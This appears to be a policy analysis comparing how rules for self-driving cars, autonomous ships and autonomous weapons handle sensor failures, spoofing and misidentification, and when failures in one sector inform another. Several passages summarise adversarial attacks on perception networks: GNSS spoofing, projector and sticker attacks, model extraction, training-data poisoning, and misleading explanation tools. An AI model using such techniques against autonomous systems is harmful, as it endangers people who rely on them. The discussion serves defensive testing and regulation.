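CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the new rules also exclude systems that assist a human driver. The rules therefore don't cover Tesla's supervised driving software.

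### Cyberattacks on cars

An older text, UN Regulation No. 155, has covered attacks on vehicles since it came into force in 2021. A manufacturer must have its cybersecurity management system certified, assess the risks to each vehicle type and show how it has reduced them. The regulation's annex of threats includes false GNSS messages and tampering with sensor measurements, with the example of a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The annex does not mention altered road signs or lasers aimed at a lidar.

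A manufacturer could still include those attacks in its risk assessment, and a strict authority could require it to. But the regulation applies to ordinary cars as well as driverless ones, and most of the threats it covers involve hacked software and communications. The people who assess those threats may have little contact with the team that tests perception. Assessing an attack that floods a lidar until a pedestrian disappears from its data requires the expertise of both groups.

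### Recalls in the United States

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the government does not approve cars before sale. None of those standards sets a general test of how well a driverless car perceives its surroundings. States can require permits, as California does. The main federal check comes after sale, when NHTSA investigates a possible defect and can order a recall.

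A safety defect is a defect that creates an unreasonable risk of a crash or injury, whatever its cause. This definition can cover misidentification, poor handling of glare, and weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took control of a Jeep through its internet connection. The same reasoning could apply to a car whose sensors a cheap laser can blind, although NHTSA would have to decide how likely such an attack must be before the risk is unreasonable.

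Companies must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. Under a separate order, which NHTSA last amended in 2025, they must report serious crashes involving automated driving within five days. NHTSA publishes the crash data, but companies can ask it to withhold the written account of the crash, the software version and whether the car was within its operational design domain. An outsider would most need those details to tell whether a crash resulted from a perception error or bad luck.

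This system produces unusually good public evidence, including the Waymo recall notices and the questions to Tesla, but the evidence usually appears after people have been exposed to the hazard. A pre-sale check can in principle catch a defect earlier, though the public rarely gets to read what the authority examined.

### The code for autonomous ships

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, even if there is a crew aboard. It does not cover warships or other government ships on non-commercial service. The code took effect on 1 July 2026. It is voluntary, so its provisions use "should" where a binding text would use "shall". IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032.

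The ship's flag state, or an organization it recognizes, judges the evidence. The developer first describes how and where the ship will operate, then assesses the risks, agrees a test plan and carries it out. Simulation may supplement full-scale tests but should not replace them. A provisional certificate allows a ship to operate during testing, within an area and period that the flag state sets. Software updates that could affect a system's security or stability can lead to a further survey.

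The benchmark is the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship", which is hard to apply to sensors. Crewed ships have run aground after losing GPS, and there is no agreed figure for how often a human lookout misses a kayak. Two flag states could reasonably set very different detection requirements under the same benchmark.

The code's treatment of sensor loss is more precise. It distinguishes the operational design domain of each system from the operational envelope of the whole ship, which describes what the ship can do safely. Suppose salt builds up on an uncrewed ship's lidar until it can no longer pick out small boats. The lidar has left its design domain. If radar and cameras are enough for the ship to continue safely, the ship is in a degraded state and may carry on. If thick fog then blinds the cameras, the ship as a whole may leave its envelope, and it should enter a fallback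 state that its designers have defined and tested, such as anchoring. If it can't reach that state, perhaps because the water is too deep to anchor, a contingency plan takes over. (One passage muddles this by using "fallback state" for a system that keeps working at reduced performance, which elsewhere in the code is a degraded state.)

A fallback must itself avoid intolerable risk, and the ship may need several independent fallbacks, depending on the risk assessment. Under the code, developers should also consider foreseeable events that affect more than one system at once, which would include the loss of a shared GNSS receiver.

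All of these steps depend on the ship detecting that something is wrong. Under the code, each autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain, but the code sets no time limit and requires no particular method. A developer could repeat the design error that hid the loss of GPS on the crewed *Royal Majesty* and still believe that its position check met the code.

Coverage of deliberate interference is broad but vague. The risk assessment includes cyber incidents along with software failures and damaged components, and the ship should have means to detect "cyber intrusion or interference", but the words "spoofing", "jamming" and "GNSS" do not appear. The most useful basis for requiring a spoofing test is in the annex on testing, under which the test plan should consider incorrect and unexpected inputs, including their order and timing. A slow GNSS drift is an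 incorrect input, so one flag state could require a spoofing test, while another could accept a test that uses only a handful of garbled messages.

The code's recording rules are a clear improvement on the evidence many accidents leave investigators. Ships should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions, and hand it over on request. IMO's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026) contained a bracketed proposal that ships also automatically record every period in a degraded state and every fallback, with the times. This would have made it much easier to count the failures that did not end in an accident, but the adopted text has only the general duty.

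The code creates no new duty to report accidents. Existing IMO rules require flag states to investigate very serious casualties, such as deaths or the loss of a ship, and to make the reports available. Under the safety management rules, lesser incidents and near misses are reported to the shipping company. If an autonomous ship followed a false position for an hour and then recovered, the incident might never become public.

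### US Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons treats accidents and attacks on the system together more fully than the civilian rules do. It counts jamming and spoofing as failures, and it requires tests to show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for further instructions. Developers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended attacks.

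The directive sets no numerical limit on misidentification. Senior defence officials review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it, and judge whether the evidence is sufficient. They can see secret test results that no outside body could, but they belong to the department that wants the weapon.

Several categories of weapon do not need this senior review, though they still need testing. They include semi-autonomous weapons and supervised defences that protect ships or bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. A semi-autonomous weapon can therefore be exempt from the review even if it uses the same network as a fully autonomous one.

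Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) propose a different criterion in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*. They would require extra oversight for any system that depends on machine learning and contributes to decisions about lethal force, with or without a human in control. One of their examples is a network that learned to recognize vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in a desert. An operator's presence does not correct the network, so their criterion fits the perception problem better than the directive's. It would also cover far more systems, and senior officials have limited time to review them.

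Simmons-Edler and colleagues also write that no binding standards govern how militaries design, validate or deploy such systems. That is fair as to shared technical standards, but it leaves out the directive, which binds the American military.

In Britain's Royal Navy, equipment authorities argue in a safety case that a machine is safe to operate, the Naval Authority certifies it, and training authorities make sure that people operate it safely. In *Autonomy is the answer, what was the question again?*, Spayne, Lacey and colleagues compare this to a car's roadworthiness certificate and its driver's licence. A machine that makes its own decisions needs something like both. Training authorities know how to examine sailors but not training data, and equipment authorities are used to more predictable software. Spayne and colleagues propose a third kind of approval for machines that are "safe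 to operate themselves", and expect that some machines will never get it. Their model was still hypothetical when they published it.

Senior officers called duty holders can also accept extra risk for military gain, and how much they can accept depends on their rank. Civilian regulators have no real equivalent. In wartime, a navy might accept an error rate that no port authority would tolerate from a cargo ship.

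### Legal review and the Geneva decision

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires member states to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but carries out legal reviews under its own policy.

A weapon is unlawful if its users cannot direct it at a specific military target. The reviewer of a weapon that recognizes targets by itself therefore needs to know how often it mistakes civilians for combatants in the conditions where commanders expect to use it. Jamming and decoys are normal in war, so a review that assumes clean sensor data would examine conditions that may be rare. However, Article 36 doesn't specify any tests, and a lawyer can only assess the data that engineers provide.

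Software updates also complicate approval, because retraining a network on new images may change its errors even if the rest of the missile stays the same. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, recommends repeated legal reviews over a system's life. Such reviews seem necessary for systems that use trained networks for recognition, but a military that updates its drones every few weeks would need a quick way to decide which updates require a new review.

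States do not have to publish these reviews or disclose that they carried one out. Article 36 also does not require a report when a weapon hits the wrong target, though other parts of the law of war require states to deal with suspected war crimes.

More specific international rules may follow. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons, and experts have two years to produce a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that governments left open whether the text will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. It is not yet clear whether the text will cover spoofing or require particular evidence about misidentification.

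### The rules side by side

| Rules | Who judges the evidence | Attacks and accidental faults together? | Reports after an incident | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 and UL 4600 | Developer, with an independent assessor under UL 4600 | Not in ISO 21448; UL 4600 includes security | None to a regulator | Nothing required |
| UN driving rules | National authorities | Largely separate; cyberattacks fall under Regulation 155 | Serious occurrences, to the authority | No general duty to publish the safety case |
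| UN Regulation 155 | National approval authority | Attacks only | Results of monitoring for attacks, at least yearly | Nothing required |
| US vehicle rules | Manufacturer before sale, NHTSA afterwards | Yes, if either creates a safety defect | Serious crashes and safety defects | Recall notices, and crash data with gaps |
| IMO code | Flag state or an organization it recognizes | Yes, in general terms | No new duty; data to investigators on request | Reports on very serious casualties, under other rules |
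| US Directive 3000.09 | Senior defence officials | Yes | Internal | The directive, but not the test evidence |
| Article 36 | The state acquiring the weapon | Not specified | None | Nothing required |
| Geneva rules | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

The UN driving rules go furthest on reporting to regulators. The January draft required manufacturers to investigate occurrences and report them to the authorities, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The draft covered critical and significant occurrences and required vehicles to record data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). But none of the rules in the table requires developers to publish how often their machines misidentified something or lost a sensor without causing harm.

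### Separate rules or common tests

The best reason for separate rules is that the same error has different consequences in different systems. A car should brake on much weaker evidence than a weapon needs to fire, so a shared limit on false negatives would be too loose for cars or too strict for weapons. The systems also have different fallbacks. Militaries have a legitimate reason to hide weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, while people who share a road with robotaxis have a strong claim to know about the vehicles' weaknesses.

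Regulators could still use the same tests for cars, ships and weapons. A test could specify the bad data without specifying whether a storm or an attacker caused it. A lidar might return nothing from a sector 20 degrees wide for two seconds, a camera might repeat one frame, or a GNSS position might drift by half a metre a second. Testers would measure how long the machine takes to detect the fault and how large its error is by then. This would also close the gap between ISO 21448 and the cybersecurity rules, because nobody would need to decide whether the fault was natural.

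Each sector would then set its own pass mark. With the navigation filter described earlier, the drift of half a metre per second could take a car out of its lane within four seconds, while a ship with 200 metres to spare on either side would take almost seven minutes to use up that margin.

Common tests would make evidence easier to compare and save suppliers from having to prove repeatedly that the same receiver works. Siddartha Khastgir, who researches safe autonomy, welcomes the UN driving rules for a similar reason. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), he argues that uniform requirements will prevent the fragmented approaches that have made extra work for developers. Spayne and colleagues looked to cars, spacecraft and medical technology for methods that a navy could adapt.

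Developers may design their systems just to pass the test. If every receiver has to detect a drift of half a metre a second, an attacker will use a quarter of a metre a second, so testers would have to vary the values and keep some secret. Feeding recorded data into the software also bypasses the antenna and the lens, and it won't reveal that a ship's speed log depends on GPS unless the test covers the whole ship. Common tests would therefore work best as a minimum that every safety case has to include. The ship code's wording on incorrect inputs already allows them, and a military could run them without publishing its results.

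## When a failure in one sector is evidence about another

Running the same tests on cars, ships and weapons would show whether they mishandle the same bad data. For now, most of the evidence comes from separate incidents, so an engineer designing a ship's lookout system has to judge whether a robotaxi crash is relevant, based on what the two machines have in common.

### Four links between sectors

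Machines in different sectors may contain the same component. At the Jammertest exercise, Kongsberg used a car to test positioning equipment that helps hold ships in place. If false signals fool the receiver in the car, they will probably fool the same model on a ship, provided it has the same software and settings and a similar antenna. Measurements such as recovery time should also apply to the ship. But the inference covers only the receiver's output, not how other equipment uses it. On the crewed *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver marked its positions as invalid and the autopilot used them anyway, though a different autopilot might have raised an alarm.

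Different components can also fail by the same mechanism. In Tempe, Uber's software lost a pedestrian's tracking history whenever it reclassified her. A ship's tracker shares no code with Uber's, but it would have the same problem if it started a new track each time a camera relabelled a boat. The crash is a good reason for the ship's engineers to check for that design, but they can't use it to estimate how often the problem would occur at sea.

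In a war zone, interference aimed at one sector can affect another. Signals probably meant for drones or missiles made merchant ships near Israel appear to be at an airport in Jordan, and interference is the most likely explanation for the grounding of the crewed *MSC Antonia*. An uncrewed ship on the same route would be exposed to the same transmissions, so AIS records from crewed ships are direct evidence of what its receiver would face. That evidence applies only to the area and period the records cover, because the interference ends when somebody switches off the transmitter. Whether the uncrewed ship would run aground depends on how else it checks its position.

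Finally, an attacker can learn from an accident. The crewed ferry *Marco Polo* sailed for three hours on a wrong position after its GPS receiver lost its signal, and the Swedish investigators published a detailed account. An attacker could cause the same loss of signal by jamming. Once a cause is public and easy to reproduce, the accident rate is no longer a guide to the risk. This doesn't apply to causes that nobody can produce at will, such as fog across a strait.

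### From robotaxis to weapons

Militaries seldom publish their failures, but companies that run self-driving cars in the United States have to report crashes to NHTSA. In *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (2026), Cummings, an engineering professor and former Navy pilot, therefore uses the cars' record to predict how AI will fail in weapons. Cummings expects similar failures because both kinds of machine increasingly use neural networks, which perform poorly in situations unlike their training data.

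Her figures for California in 2023 sort the crashes into four categories:

| Category | Share of crashes | Part of the software | Typical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible false detections | 50% | Perception | The car brakes hard and the driver behind hits it |
| Unexpected actions by others | 33% | Planning | A driver backs into the car's path and the car does not slow down |
| Missed detections | 10% | Perception | The car hits a pole or a gate |
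| Planning mistakes | 7% | Planning | The car takes a poor path around a cyclist |

According to Cummings, developers had anticipated only missed detections and planning mistakes, which together account for 17% of the crashes. The other 83% fell into categories that emerged once the cars were on public roads. A simulator contains only what its designers thought to include, so a military that tested its weapons only in simulation might never discover the equivalent problems. Cummings wants governments to build physical test ranges, share the cost with companies and agree on test protocols with other countries. She does not recommend banning AI in weapons, because the same technology is also used in household devices and commercial aircraft route planners.

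The case for physical testing is strong, but the record of self-driving cars supports long exposure to real traffic more than testing on ranges. Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) reports that the underlying study found a Waymo crash rate of about 1,000 per 100 million miles, or one every 100,000 miles. A single car driving 200 miles a day on a range would take 500 days to cover 100,000 miles, and it wouldn't encounter careless driving unless the testers staged it. Weapons can't be tested on public streets, however, so a range with real sensors, real weather and an opposing team may be the closest substitute.

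Cummings also points out that every self-driving car company relies on remote staff, who interpret difficult scenes for the cars or take control. The crash record therefore measures the car and its human helpers together. Weapons often move too fast for anyone to help, so the cars' record may make the software look more reliable than it would be in a weapon.

### Did the cars brake for nothing?

The 50% figure depends on an inference. The category is called "possible" false detections, but Cummings then describes the cars in it as braking for obstacles that did not exist. A car hit from behind may have braked for a real pedestrian or been waiting at a red light.

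Cummings compares the 50% with about 30% for human drivers, but the share of crashes in which a vehicle is hit from behind can rise without any false detections. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes per million miles and are hit from behind in three of them. If a self-driving car is hit from behind just as often but avoids four of the other seven crashes, it is hit from behind in three of its six crashes, or 50%.

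Comparing crash rates per mile avoids this problem. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) did this with California records from October 2014 to March 2020. Its figures for human drivers came from recording equipment in the cars of more than 3,500 volunteers, so they included minor bumps that drivers never report to the police.

| Vehicles | Hit from behind, per million miles | 95% confidence interval |
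|---|---|---|
| All automated cars | 17.2 | 14.2 to 20.7 |
| Waymo, mainly suburban Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5 to 14.0 |
| Cruise, mainly downtown San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5 to 56.0 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0 to 4.3 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1 to 9.4 |
| Human drivers, dense urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0 to 16.0 |

Other vehicles hit the automated cars more often, but part of the gap comes from where the cars were driving. The difference between Waymo and human drivers in business areas could be due to chance. Cruise's rate is far above the human urban rate, but the latter is based on only about five crashes. Few American cities are also as dense as San Francisco.

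Goodall then separated moving cars from stopped ones. While moving, human drivers in business and industrial areas were hit 6.5 times per million miles, and automated cars on all roads were hit 8.4 times, which is not a significant difference. While stopped, human drivers were hit 1.8 times per million miles and automated cars 8.9 times. Goodall concludes that if the automated cars' behaviour contributed to these crashes, when and where they stopped probably mattered more than how hard they braked. For example, a car that stops completely before turning right at a red light may surprise the driver behind, even though it has detected everything correctly.

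That explanation fits Waymo, whose cars were stationary in 37 of 47 such crashes, better than Cruise, whose cars were moving in 47 of 67. It also doesn't rule out false detections, since a stationary car may have stopped a few seconds earlier for something that wasn't there. Goodall's data ends before Cummings's begins, so it can be used to test her reasoning but not her count.

The count comes from one state. Cummings labels it 2023, but according to Land Line, the study behind it covered more than 200 crashes by Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars between December 2021 and November 2023. With a sample that size, chance would shift the 50% by only about seven percentage points either way. Changes in fleets and software since then are a bigger problem. Waymo later recorded 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so the old mix of crashes is a poor description of its cars in 2026.

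False detections are a real problem. Land Line reported in March 2025 that NHTSA was investigating Zoox cars that had braked suddenly and been hit from behind. To find out how common false detections are, investigators would have to compare video of the road with what each car's software reported just before it braked.

Cummings's remarks on generative AI are out of date and are no basis for judging the models available in late 2026. They rely on studies published between 2020 and 2024, mostly of GPT-4 and older models, and one figure, 53% accuracy in spatial reasoning, comes from a paper about image generators. Her more general demand for testing doesn't depend on those studies, because a military that puts a newer model into a weapon would still have to measure how well that model does the job.

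She also ranks AI systems by how much harm they could do and how "non-deterministic" they are, and places generative AI in weapons at the top of both scales. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. By that definition, an ordinary trained object detector is usually deterministic. Its main weakness is that nobody can reliably predict its output for a new image, and repeating a test does not reveal this weakness.

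### Deceived weapons and human control

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, argue from deliberate attacks rather than crashes. They cite networks that labelled a school bus as an ostrich, labelled altered pictures of turtles as rifles, and read a real stop sign as a speed limit after researchers shone a cheap projector on it. Amoroso and colleagues infer that an enemy could trick an autonomous weapon into attacking its own side or a protected civilian vehicle.

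This is a sound argument that such attacks are possible, but the experiments can't show how often they would succeed in war. Sticker attacks mostly failed when Wang and colleagues tried them on cars already on sale, probably in part because carmakers keep their networks secret, as militaries do. But an army that fires thousands of drones will lose some intact, and an enemy who recovers one can study its network. Amoroso and colleagues also describe attacks that repeatedly query a trained network to extract information about its training data, and others that corrupt the data before training begins.

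They propose that a person be able to stop the weapon, since no human operator would mistake a bus for an ostrich. They favour a precautionary approach, with a high standard of human control while so much about these weaknesses is uncertain. But they recognize that attackers can also mislead the operator. In one experiment they cite, a network correctly identified a truck in an altered picture, but the software meant to explain the answer pointed only to the cloudy sky. An operator relying on such explanations could reject a correct identification or approve a wrong one.

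A person is a good safeguard against an adversarial patch only if they can see the original image and have time to examine it. Patriot operators in 2003 had labels based on radar data but no picture of the aircraft to check. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper addressed to the US Congress, recommends a legal minimum of five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with exceptions for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to notice a school bus in a clear picture, but hardly enough to discover that an IFF system has failed.

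Amoroso and colleagues also support a proposal that weapons automatically record how operators were involved in each attack. Those records could help investigators tell whether an operator made a mistake or a sensor was spoofed.

### Failures that are foreseeable in kind

Holland Michel calls the failures of military autonomous systems "known unknowns", because developers can be sure some will happen but can't foresee exactly which. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the most common problems with the data these systems use, which may be incomplete, poor in quality, false, or different from the data the developers used. Poor quality corresponds to sensor degradation and false data to spoofing. Incomplete data and data that differs from the developers' are common causes of misidentification.

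Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* illustrates the difference between known and unknown weaknesses. In a 2020 demonstration, a company's targeting software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. Soldiers who knew about that error could watch for it. But if an infrared sensor misidentified a cluster of warm radiators as people, and nobody had seen this error in testing, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the identification until after the shooting.

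Failures in other sectors are most useful for identifying kinds of error. A weapons tester who reads about robotaxis misjudging flooded roads can learn to include surfaces whose danger is invisible from above, but not which surfaces will confuse a particular drone. Scharre divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict its behaviour and the ability to correct it. Evidence from other sectors can improve prediction, but it doesn't give an operator more time to correct the system.

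A failure in one sector may also affect who is responsible for a similar failure in another. Spazian and colleagues describe a paradox: it may be impossible to blame anyone for a specific failure that nobody could have anticipated, yet everyone knows that such systems fail, and that knowledge may itself be a reason to expect harm. Once a failure has been publicized, it is harder to claim that a similar one was unforeseeable. After the NTSB's report on Tempe, a developer whose tracker discards an object's history can no longer plausibly make that claim about the resulting accident, even if the tracker is on a ship.

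Simple automated systems can also fail in ways nobody foresees. Nobody foresaw how the GPS receiver and autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* would interact to cause a failure, although both followed simple rules and the ship had a full crew. Holland Michel therefore overstates the contrast in UNIDIR (2021), the announcement of the report, by describing autonomous systems as "unique" because their failures are wide-ranging, inevitable and unforeseeable. Trained networks probably do fail unexpectedly more often than simpler systems.

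### What blocks transfer

A machine's sector is a poor guide to how it fails. ARI distinguishes older weapons such as Aegis and Patriot, which follow rules that engineers wrote, from newer ones that use trained neural networks. Patriot's misidentifications in 2003 are therefore weak evidence of how a drone's image-recognition network will err, and a robotaxi's network may be a better comparison. The Patriot cases are still good evidence of how people behave when they trust a machine's labels.

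Base rates differ too, since a car meets pedestrians all day, while a weapon may search thousands of harmless objects for each legitimate target.

A detector's error rates depend partly on how harmful its designers consider each kind of error, because they choose the detection threshold. *Phantom Braking in Automated Vehicles* analyses needless braking with signal detection theory, which treats misses and false alarms as a trade-off. Suppose a detector's scores for real and harmless objects follow two bell curves of equal width, with means five standard deviations apart. A carmaker who sets the threshold to miss one real object in 1,000 will get false alarms from 28 harmless objects in 1,000. A weapons designer who allows only one false alarm in 1,000 will miss 28 real objects in 1,000. Using the car's false-alarm rate in a study of the weapon would therefore overstate the weapon's rate by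 a factor of 28, even though the detector is identical. To apply the car's results to the weapon, a tester would need the error rates at every threshold.

Adversaries can make even a well-measured failure rate useless. Almost nobody tries to hide from a robotaxi, but soldiers hide from weapons and build decoys to attract them. Merchant ships near a war zone fall in between, because they receive false signals meant for other targets.

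Training data limits how well a system works in a new place, even within the same sector. ARI gives the example of a network trained on aerial images of Houston, which would perform poorly over Russia or Germany. DSIAC's *A new take on modeling simulation for improved autonomy* makes the same point about a drone that moves from a dense city to the coast. A ship's detector that works well in one harbour would also need new tests before anyone relied on it among the fishing boats of another.

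What happens after an error depends on the system's fallback, and fallbacks differ greatly between sectors. A car can stop, a ship drifts, and a weapon can hold fire.

Methods of managing a system may transfer between sectors more easily than failure rates do. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, draws on Tesla and the tractor maker John Deere for lessons about how users come to trust autonomous machines and how companies use feedback from those users. But drivers and farmers build that trust mostly without anyone jamming their equipment, so soldiers could trust a similar machine too much. Daniels also recommends testing military AI in battlefield conditions that were absent from its training, which would help expose such misplaced trust.

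### A test for carrying a finding over

An engineer who wants to use a finding from another sector can ask five questions:

1. What failed, described without naming the sector?
2. Does the other machine contain the same component or the same design flaw?
3. Can the input that caused the failure reach it, by accident or because somebody sends it?
4. What could stop the error before the machine acts on it, and how long would that take?
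5. Do the base rates, thresholds, training data and adversaries match those behind the published numbers?

If the answer to the second or third question is no, the finding does not carry over. If both answers are yes, the engineer should test for the failure, and the answer to the fourth question shows how serious it could be. The numbers carry over only if the answer to the fifth is also yes.

Stated without reference to cars, the finding from the Tempe crash is that software that discards an object's history when its label changes will treat a moving object as stationary. Engineers working on an uncrewed cargo ship can check whether their tracker does this. If it builds tracks from radar echoes and only attaches the camera's labels to them, a new label doesn't delete the history, and the finding does not apply.

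If a new label does start a new track, a distant fishing boat could trigger this by looking like a buoy one moment and a yacht the next. Suppose the boat is crossing at 6 knots and the radar measures its position every 2.5 seconds, with a typical error of 30 metres. Ten seconds after the label changes, the estimated speed is typically off by about 7 knots, more than the boat's actual speed. After a minute the error is under 1 knot. In that minute a ship making 12 knots covers 370 metres, which matters little if the boat is two miles away but is 40% of the distance if the boat is half a mile ahead. If the label changes every 20 seconds, the ship might never get a good estimate.

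The engineers should therefore run simulations in which labels change at different distances and intervals. The times and distances from Tempe would not apply.

Cummings found that a trained network can report an object that is not there. A drone that uses such a network to search for vehicles with a camera can make the same error. Cummings mentions shadows and a low sun as possible triggers, and a drone will meet both. An operator who checks the picture may stop the error, but if the drone has lost its link, perhaps nothing will. The finding is a good reason to fly the drone over empty ground at dawn and count its false targets.

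The 50% does not apply to the drone, because it is a share of car crashes rather than an error rate. The drone's designers need to know how many of its reported targets would be real. Suppose it searches an area with two enemy vehicles and 5,000 harmless objects, using the detector above at the weapon designer's threshold. On average it reports 1.94 real targets and five false ones, so only 28% of its reports are correct. To reach the 91% from the earlier firing example without missing more real targets, it could wrongly report at most about one harmless object in 26,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would require testing it on about 78,000 varied harmless objects with no errors. The designers could not stage that many on a physical range, so they would need recorded images for most of them. They could use the range to look for errors caused by conditions that nobody had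 thought to include in the recordings.
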